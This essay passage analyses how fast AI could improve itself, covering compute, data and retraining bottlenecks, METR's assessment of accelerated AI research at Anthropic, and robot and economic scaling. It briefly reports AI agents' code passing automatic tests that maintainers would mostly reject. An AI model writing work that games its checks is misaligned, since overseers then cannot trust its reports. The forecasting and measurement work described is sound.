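The growth equation treats research as pure thinking, but people who research AI spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which need chips. Whether a shortage of chips would hold back a large number of machine researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Below 1, a shortage of one input eventually limits output, however much there is of the other. Above 1, plenty of one input can make up for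 a shortage of the other.

Suppose that thinking and experiments contribute equally to research, and that thinking grows a millionfold while the number of experiments stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, research output doesn't quite double. If it is 2, output grows about 250,000-fold. Tadepalli reports that published estimates for AI research range from fixed proportions to good substitutes, so they rule out almost nothing.

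The speed of improvement seems to depend on how large a useful experiment has to be. Chan and colleagues report a study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, whose limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. For example, a laboratory might have enough chips for fifty experiments a month, each at a tenth of the scale of its largest model. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same experiments need half as much computing power. But the laboratory can now also train a model that is twice as large in effect, so experiments at a tenth of the new scale need as much computing power as the old ones did, and it can still run only fifty a month.

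Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this. Some improvements need hardly any experiments because a programmer can work them out on paper. But small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. The transformer, for example, gives relatively small gains at low compute.

If experiments did turn out to be the limit, the supply of chips would limit the speed of the takeoff. With r = 1 and a chip supply that doubled every two years, software efficiency would also double every two years, so ten doublings would take twenty years. That would rule out an intelligence explosion in the usual sense, but it would still leave most of the century for further progress.

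The AI researchers also need chips to run on. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person up to eight hours. At that rate, the computers could run about twenty million AI researchers, or between two million and 200 million allowing for error. The leading companies employ a few thousand people. The calculation assumes that an expert AI researcher would need no more computing power than today's models.

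A reader of Astral Codex Ten (2023) suggested that companies might put 90% of human-level AIs to work on stock trading, medical research and other profitable tasks instead of AI research. In the growth equation, this would leave r unchanged, but with l = 1.2 each doubling would take 16 times as long, so ten would take about 31 years instead of 23 months. However, even a tenth of two million researchers is far more than any laboratory has now, and the four-month first doubling roughly reflects what the present human staff achieve. Research would therefore fall below today's pace only if companies diverted much more than 90% of the machines.

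### Tasks that only people can do

In the growth equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His own model divides AI research into many tasks that complement one another. AI can improve in two ways. Its capability is the share of tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency is the amount of work it does per chip on the tasks it can do. People must do the rest. If there are L human researchers, AI can do a share α of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, research output can never exceed

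L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

however many AI researchers there are. The limit depends heavily on σ, for which he uses a central value of 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0 | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

Efficiency alone therefore cannot sustain an explosion, because the tasks still done by people limit the pace of research, which economists call the Baumol effect. Capability alone cannot sustain one either, because without gains in efficiency, a fixed number of chips has to spread the same total amount of AI labour over more tasks. An explosion requires both kinds of improvement to outpace the growing difficulty of research, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a deficit in the other. It does not require full automation, provided that the share of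 tasks left to people shrinks fast enough.

Each kind of improvement has its own r. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by that of research staff, 0.86, both in log units per year, and gets 1.07. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research. He uses METR's time horizon and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to conclude that each doubling of the horizon lets machines take over about 60% of the remaining human work. Roughly half the growth of the horizon came from bigger computers, so he counts only the 46% that another study attributes to software. This gives an r of 3.45 for capability, far above the 1 required for an explosion.

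Both central values pass, though efficiency does so only narrowly. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and 49% produced an explosion. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. He warns that 49% is not a probability, because it reflects how he chose the ranges. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on growth in efficiency. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

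The capability estimate assumes that AI research consists of tasks like METR's, only longer. If some parts of research, such as choosing a problem worth years of work, are hard for other reasons, AI might not get better at them as its time horizon rises. Tadepalli also leaves out the chips that experiments need, and accounting for them would make an explosion less likely. Tadepalli treats AI with better judgement than any person as merely more efficient, which may make an explosion look less likely than it is.

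### Retraining and the length of the loop

Improvements to a model often take effect only after developers train a new one, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved successor that continues the work. He shows that the generation time determines what kind of intelligence explosion is possible.

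If every loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of loops fit into any period. Each improves the software by a finite amount, however large, so the software cannot become infinitely efficient by a particular date. Efficiency can grow without limit in a finite time only if the loop times shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described such a case in 1985. If AIs doing the research double the speed of computers in two years, they then think twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete after four years.

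The time each generation takes will probably stop shrinking well before it reaches zero. Ord notes that some loops take seconds, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model, but these change only a small part of what makes the system good at research. Loops that involve a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. If each loop improves the system by a fixed proportion, which Ord finds plausible, growth during an explosion might speed up while machines replace human researchers, settle at a much faster but steady rate once the loop can get no shorter, and finally level off.

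A minimum generation time would slow the earlier example only moderately. At r = 1.2, the fourth doubling and all later ones take less than three months each. If every doubling needed its own three-month training run, ten would take 31 months instead of 23. A run might also deliver more than one doubling, and Chan and colleagues mention ways to shorten the wait, such as improving the same model repeatedly after its main training or making training itself more efficient. The need to retrain rules out Bostrom's fast class, which takes minutes to days, but not the moderate one.

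Ord also shows that nobody can tell from the growth so far whether an explosion will continue to completion. If a measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that, it would be growing faster than any exponential, but it would not necessarily approach infinity at any particular date. Similarly, we can infer little from an r of 1.2 measured on today's systems about r when the software is a thousand times as efficient.

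### Data that do not exist yet

AI has learned mostly from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of new text is growing too slowly to support the current pace beyond about 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have worked around this limit by having models attempt problems and training them on the attempts, which a computer can check. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an AI system can change a program and measure whether the change helped.

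Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports a disagreement about how far this improvement can go. Tom Davidson expects AI researchers to find learning methods that need much less data. Human learning shows that such methods are possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's driverless cars needed. A system with such a method could learn law or medicine from a modest number of human examples.

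Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that the missing data concern AI research itself. Much of the skill, such as knowing which experiments are worth running and how to manage a computing cluster the size of a small town, exists only in people's heads, and better learning methods can't extract what nobody has recorded. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chip-maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, it would take months to gather enough material, and the first attempt to learn from it would fail. He expects delays like this to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

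Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, supports part of Reed's case. One of his projects needs experts in attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. He says that companies would "just produce slop" if they tried to build such exercises too quickly. But his evidence is about what people can produce today, and expert AI systems might be able to build the exercises themselves.

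Reed's and Davidson's estimates differ by several years. *AI 2027* predicts that superhuman AI will follow within a year of automated research, and a delay of that size would discredit the prediction. Over a century, the delay matters little, about as little as the difference between r = 1.2 and r = 0.8 over ten doublings.

### Ceilings

A lasting ceiling on progress would matter more. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten listed technologies that improved rapidly and then almost stopped. Aircraft speeds rose from the Wright brothers' 56 kilometres an hour to more than three times the speed of sound by the mid-1960s, and the record has hardly changed since. The clock speed of desktop processors rose from 200 megahertz in 1995 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, but had reached only 5.3 gigahertz by 2022. Physics and cost stopped these trends, and decades of better computers for engineers did little to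 restart them.

Processors kept getting faster overall because manufacturers put several cores on one chip. One measure of progress can therefore reach a limit while others keep rising, and software could improve in many ways.

Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, since there are physical and computational limits to how efficient any program can be. Nobody knows how far away these limits are. The human brain learns from little data and uses about as much power as a light bulb, which suggests that present AI is well short of them. Ord adds that an explosion could stall much earlier, at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or for lack of data on some subject. Such a limit might last until researchers found a new approach, which could take a long time if AI could not find one either. A takeoff would remain unfinished after a hundred years only if the limit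 were not far above human ability and lasted for most of that time.

### Why continuous progress can still be fast

AI has improved gradually, with each model somewhat better than the last, and some people find this reassuring. In an essay published by the newsletter Planned Obsolescence before GPT-5, Davidson agreed that progress would probably remain continuous but expected the transition to superhuman AI to take less than a year. Training a model takes far more computing power than running a single copy, so a company that has just trained one can run a huge number of them on the same chips. Davidson estimated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could have run it on about 300,000 tasks at once. If a later model matched the average researcher at OpenAI, the company's research staff could grow from hundreds to tens of millions. Progress would then follow the same kind of curve as before, but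 much faster.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten illustrated the same point by quoting a comparison with Mount Everest. Its slopes are continuous, because moving one millimetre never changes your height much, but they are still too steep for most people to want to ski down.

In the example with r = 1.2, software efficiency rises smoothly. If the company releases a new model only once a year, the first release after the research becomes fully automated is about 12 times as efficient as the model before it, and the second is about 150 times as efficient as the first. Customers who saw only the releases would conclude that something extraordinary had happened in the second year, while researchers inside the company would have seen a smooth acceleration throughout.

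## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

Growth models of a takeoff use data from years when people did nearly all the research. AI now does part of it at the leading companies, so researchers can look for the acceleration directly. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the AI Futures Project used in its November forecasts. It estimates that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

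### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

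Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models and records of how efficient its training methods had become. It also shared figures on headcount, training compute, code and spending on AI agents, along with internal surveys of how much AI helped each team. It withheld a few things it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

In return for this access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers cannot see the redacted evidence, so they have to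 rely on METR's judgement of how to interpret it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that withholding this information made METR's work harder to check. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

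Anthropic had not been exaggerating its pace in public, even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and investors like fast progress. METR compared the company's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The result surprised METR's own team, so wishful analysis is a less likely explanation.

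### A doubling on Anthropic's index

No single test can track AI for long, because models soon approach the maximum score. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In simplified form, the index assumes that a model with capability C, taking a test of difficulty D, gets a score of

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A computer looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 points.

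Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, using both internal and public tests. METR found that the AECI of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR put the acceleration at about 2 times, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

The confidence interval covers the noise in the data under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, its estimates ranged from 1.1, or hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The method includes a choice of where the faster trend begins. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example from spring 2026, when Anthropic published scores for Claude Mythos Preview.

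| Faster trend begins with | Earlier growth, points a year | Later growth, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the start by one release more than doubled the estimated acceleration. The higher figure comes almost entirely from the gap of about eight points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out two months apart. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model than Mythos Preview, scored only about one point above the old trend line. The scores available at the time were therefore consistent with a single large jump followed by the usual rate of progress.

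Three unreleased Anthropic models made it less likely that there was one jump in pace and no other change. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thought a single jump could explain the results from the public models, but not once the internal ones were added. The best evidence that the faster pace has continued therefore comes from models that outsiders cannot test.

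Taking the ratio of two growth rates also assumes that a point on the index is worth the same everywhere on the scale. In the formula, each point corresponds to a fixed change in the odds of success on a given test, but nobody has shown that going from 160 to 170 is as useful, or as hard to achieve, as going from 130 to 140.

### Graded tasks and a slow start

METR limited its main conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, explain that a computer or a language model can grade such tasks, unlike messier work whose goals are hard to define. Even in programming, automatic grades can differ greatly from human judgment. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 study of AI agents' code that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The software's maintainers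 would have rejected about half of it. If models are improving faster at passing tests than at useful work, the AECI exaggerates the acceleration.

The baseline is another difficulty. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, or its early models' scores may be too low. Either would make ordinary progress afterwards look like a sharp acceleration. In the spring figures, 28.8 points a year is 1.86 times the earlier rate of 15.5, but would be only 1.44 times an earlier rate of 20. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so its scores understate what the models can do.

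METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates rose again shortly before the study ended, and the AECI sometimes grew more slowly than the models' effects on real work. These possibilities explain why METR's range extends up to 3, though they don't cancel out the others.

### From twelve times to two

Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for Claude Mythos 5. METR took these numbers from interviews and informal Slack polls, and considered them hard to interpret.

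Employees could be right about their own tasks even though the company is only twice as fast. A research project might take 100 days: 40 for writing code, 30 for waiting while experiments run, and 30 for choosing what to try and discussing the results. An AI that makes coding twelve times as fast reduces the 40 days to a little over three, but the project still takes 63 days, so it is only 1.6 times as fast. If several teams share the same chips, faster coding may also lengthen the queue for experiments, and the 30 days of waiting could become 40.

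People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, so a task's speedup can overstate the value gained. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much more value they created with AI. If a researcher spends an hour using AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken a 40-hour week by hand, the work is 40 times as fast. But if the chart was worth only two hours of the researcher's time, the researcher would not have built it by hand, and the net gain is one hour.

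METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a similar staff survey, which it concluded provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers about productivity. The larger autumn numbers came from informal polls, so they deserve at least as much caution.

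Counting lines of code doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, but it can overstate productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argued that the increase implied coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output.

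This can follow from a common assumption in economics, that research output is C^s · E^(1−s), where C is the amount of code, E is everything else a researcher does, and s is the weight of coding. If E stays the same and coding has a weight of one third, eight times the code doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. With a weight of one half, output is multiplied by 2.8. Kwa assumed that a line of code was as useful and concise as before 2025, but AI makes code so easy to produce that people may write more than they need. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

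Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a clearer definition of a fourfold productivity gain. AI has produced such a gain if the company would be equally happy to keep using AI or to give it up entirely and have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The essay considers a fourfold gain by this definition very unlikely.

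### The help a doubling would require

METR's estimate may require a gain of about that size. Part of a model's improvement comes from larger training runs, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from compute, and that this half continued at the old rate. The half that came from research would then have to run at 2.8 times its old rate for total progress to run at 1.9 times. If people and machines also duplicate some of each other's work, as in the earlier example where twice the researchers made 62% more progress, the company would need more than four times as much research effort.

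This is why METR had not expected a clear acceleration. Because of diminishing returns and dependence on compute, other inputs have to increase a great deal to double the overall pace. Either AI was helping more than Redwood Research thought plausible in the case of Mythos, or the index was rising faster than the models' general ability. The public evidence fits both explanations, and each could be partly true.

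METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the added 1.0, so the company would have worked at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then have made it about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). METR could not compare Anthropic with a version of the company working without AI. It based its guess partly on ruling out compute as the explanation and partly on what staff told it, and called the judgement substantially uncertain.

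The timing complicates this explanation. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role when progress sped up in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since. A single faster trend beginning in October 2025 cannot show when one cause took over from another. If the original causes persisted and AI added to them, progress should have sped up further during 2026. Some of METR's data did show recent increases, but readers can do little to check this using the public version.

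Anthropic has also tried to measure automation directly. In September 2026 it said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. According to an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

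The 26% is a share of the work, not a speed-up. If that share needed no human time and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. Most of the benefit so far seems to come from AI helping people with work they still lead. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thought that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, looked at the field in general and found good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but a much weaker understanding of how much this would accelerate AI.

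### Signs of acceleration elsewhere

An earlier acceleration in the public index had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% that October. Both changes came around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and began to rely more on training by trial and error.

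Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress has sped up, using four measures of capability. For each measure, Epoch fitted a straight line, a hyperbola (which rises ever more steeply) and other curves to part of the data, then checked which curve best predicted the rest. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

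Models without this kind of reasoning improved more slowly. In Epoch AI's table, the best score among them rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, or about 9.5 points a year. Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, reached 154 by November 2025, or almost 17 points a year from the same starting point. The public trend remained fairly steady after the change. Epoch put it at 14 points a year since September 2024, using data up to September 2026.

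The 2024 change is a useful precedent because a new method nearly doubled the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. METR's baseline for Anthropic begins in March 2024, so most of it falls after that change. If Anthropic had kept up with the industry until then and both accelerations were real, its pace in late 2026 would be about 3.6 times its pace in early 2024. That seems high, which is another reason to suspect that the company's baseline was low.

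Other companies have published less. According to thezvi, OpenAI, which had found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, released figures in late November on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, and suggested that other developers do the same so outsiders could monitor the pace. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The measure does not depend on the choice of tests, but it covers only the part of training in which a model learns to predict text, and much of the reasoning models' progress came from later training.

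Revenue provides a check from outside the laboratory, since customers pay only for what they find useful. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

These totals can accelerate even if no company does. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. If one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster company becomes a larger part of the total. Similarly, the best score in AI could start to rise faster because a company that had always been improving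 faster took the lead. Todd's figures would show a real acceleration if Anthropic kept growing 10-fold after it became the larger company, which is harder than growing that fast from a small base.

### A doubled pace or a rising one

Much of the alarm about METR's study concerned what might happen next. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy, and Cotra thought it had already crossed it.

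Anthropic crosses this threshold when its overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's figures are too uncertain to settle whether it has. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. If the baseline was unusually slow, the fastest earlier rate was higher than METR's comparison suggests. On a less strict reading of the policy, such as Cotra's, one can reasonably conclude that the company has crossed the threshold.

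METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new ideas would stop progress in the following twelve months. It was not confident in this finding because its understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. The absence of a bottleneck doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, since it could continue at a constant rate.

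In the growth equation used for takeoffs, research effort must keep growing just to maintain a constant pace of progress, because problems get harder as software improves. By Tadepalli's efficiency figures, research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year before AI helped significantly. To maintain a doubled pace of progress, total research effort, including AI's contribution, would have to grow about 5.6-fold a year. If AI's help stopped growing after it had doubled the pace, and staff kept growing at the earlier rate, about half of the extra speed would disappear within six months.

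A self-sustaining acceleration would require still more. It depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort. If making the software eight times as efficient (three doublings) only doubled the effort, then with r at 1.07 the feedback would have to be nearly three times as strong to sustain itself without more staff or chips. The shortfall depends on the assumed eightfold gain, which nobody has measured well. But a model can save its users a great deal of time and still leave the feedback too weak. In work that METR summarised in July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham analysed when the feedback would be strong enough.

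If a company doubles its pace by spending four times as much on AI agents and experiments, each point on the index costs twice as much. Rapidly growing revenue can pay for this for several years, but the spending would eventually outgrow the economy. METR had data on Anthropic's spending on agents. If such figures were published regularly, outsiders could calculate whether progress was becoming cheaper or more expensive, and therefore whether better AI or more money was behind the acceleration.

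The feedback is weak today, but it could strengthen considerably by the time AI does all the research. While people lead the work, a better model speeds up only the parts it can do. Once AI does all of it, more efficient software also means more AI researchers. Mathematics shows how quickly a field can change once models can finish whole pieces of work. thezvi reports that by late November 2026 Anthropic had used Claude to shorten its claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000.

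AI's success in mathematics is better evidence that AI could take over the reasoning in AI research than that the whole process would speed up by the same amount. A computer can check a proof without running an experiment on thousands of chips, and a mathematician can use a proof however long it took to find. AI research also requires deciding which expensive experiments to run.

More measurements could distinguish a steady pace from a rising one, but they would take time. Suppose Anthropic's index is now rising at 31 points a year, twice its earlier rate of 15.5. The rate could stay at 31, or it could keep rising smoothly, doubling every year.

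| Time from now | Total gain if the pace stays the same | Total gain if the pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15.5 points | 18.5 points |
| 1 year | 31 points | 45 points |
| 2 years | 62 points | 134 points |

After six months the two paths differ by only three points. Epoch's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro alone was almost seven points wide, so a new model's score could fit either path. After a year they would differ by 14 points, which should be detectable from a few well-tested models. If AI's help had stopped growing and the pace was falling back, the gain would be less than 31 points.

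The scores would still not identify the cause. To identify it, a company could randomly assign some research projects to teams that use only an older model, and compare how long projects take with and without the newer one. Such a trial would slow down a company in a race, and each project would have to run from the first idea to a finished result, because a trial of coding alone would miss the waiting and the choice of experiments. Scores on messy tasks graded by people would help show whether the acceleration extends beyond work that a computer can check. Similar data from another company would reduce the reliance on Anthropic's uncertain baseline.

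How much the acceleration matters over a century depends on how much research remains. If the rest would take thirty years at the old pace, it would finish well before 2126 whether the acceleration lasts or fades. If it would take 150 years, permanently doubling the pace would cut that to 75, within the century, but a gain that fades after a year or two would not be enough.

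## How fast machines could take over physical and economic work

Software that outperformed every engineer and manager in the world would still depend on people to make its chips, wire and cool its buildings, and keep the power on. To replace people, machines would have to mine, build, carry, repair and generate electricity, which would take an enormous amount of equipment. Building that equipment could be slow even after a fast takeoff.

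### From a million robots to a billion

Suppose the world has a million robots that can do most manual jobs. A robot that works almost round the clock works about as many hours as four full-time employees, so a billion of them could do the work of four billion people, more than the world's workforce. Going from a million to a billion takes about ten doublings. Doing that within a century would require growth of at least about 7% a year, or a doubling every ten years. The world economy grows at about 3% a year and doubles every 23 years, so robots that multiplied at that rate would need 230 years.

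The number of robots has grown faster than that. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how quickly the yearly output of several kinds of robot doubled between 2022 and 2025. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) gives doubling times for the number of robots in the world and for the computing power a dollar buys.

| What is growing | Recent doubling time | Ten doublings at that pace |
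|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots made per year | 6 months | 5 years |
| Four-legged robots made per year | 10 months | 8 years |
| AI chips, computing power per dollar | about 2 years | 20 years |
| Drones made per year | 33 months | 28 years |
| Wheeled robots made per year, mostly vacuum cleaners | 42 months | 35 years |
| Robots in the world | 6 years | 60 years |
| Robotic arms made per year | 98 months | 82 years |
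| World economy | 23 years | 230 years |
| World electricity generation | about 24 years | 240 years |

Every kind of robot in the table meets the ten-year limit, but none can do most manual jobs. Factories made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and Denain and Rivière note that customers bought most of them for research or marketing. Output can easily double every six months when it starts from a few hundred machines.

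Electricity is less of an obstacle than its place in the table suggests. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes in his forum post *The AI industrial explosion part 1* that a robot draws about one kilowatt. At that rate, a billion robots running day and night would use just over a quarter of the electricity the world generates today. Replacing worn-out robots could be harder. If each lasts five years, factories would have to make 200 million a year just to keep a billion in service. By Denain and Rivière's estimate of the floor space needed, that would take about 400 plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas.

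### How fast factories could respond

Until a useful general-purpose robot exists, nobody has much reason to build those plants. To estimate how fast production could grow after that, Denain and Rivière studied cases in which a war suddenly increased demand. American output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, as car factories switched to military production. Across the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose 1.4- to 2.2-fold. A similar increase would make output of drones or robotic arms double every 10 to 16 months. However, even with wartime urgency and government funding, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

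A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducer factories don't need clean rooms as chip factories do, so Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. Dexterous hands would use many more small joints and could triple the number of reducers per robot.

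If the surge came at the end of 2027, they think factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years later. If output started at the lower figure and then doubled every two years, the billionth humanoid would be built in about 2043. If it doubled only every ten years, that would happen in about 2069. Both counts include robots that have since worn out. These calculations assume that people still run the factories and that a robot worth buying in such numbers exists by 2027. The second assumption is much less certain than the ability to manufacture the robots.

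### Three speeds of economic growth

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three modes of growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years under farming. In one of his fits, the doubling time under industry eventually falls to 6.3 years. Each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Each of the first two modes multiplied output by a few hundred before the next took over, and industry has now done about the same. Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

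His earlier message to a mailing list, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave a doubling time of between one month and four years. Ten doublings would therefore take between ten months and forty years. All of these estimates would fit the build-out into a century, but they come from very little evidence. Three modes provide only two transitions, which is too few to show that a third is due. Economists also have to reconstruct Stone Age output from guesses about population and income. The estimate for industry looks wrong so far, because a doubling every 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, about four times the actual rate.

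Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. Productivity is the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital doesn't explain. If it goes from 100 to 102 to 104, for example, its growth rate starts at 2% and falls to 1% by the time it reaches 200. This is a good reason not to expect ever-faster growth from new ideas alone. It is a weaker objection to growth from making more workers, which needs no gain in productivity.

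### An economy that makes its own workers

Today, a firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets much less than twice the output, because the new machines have nobody to run them. If factories can also make the workers, the economy can double both and produce twice as much. Output then grows by a percentage that depends on how much of it the owners reinvest:

g = s/v − δ

The yearly growth rate is g = s/v − δ, where s is the share of output reinvested, v is the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a v of 2.5 and a δ of 5% as starting values for the American economy, along with an s of 20%, which gives growth of 3%. If robots could do all the work and cost little compared with the rest of the capital stock, raising s to 30% would give 7% growth,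 or about ten doublings in a century. Reinvesting everything would give 35%, or a doubling roughly every two years. Neither rate would require any new inventions after the robots.

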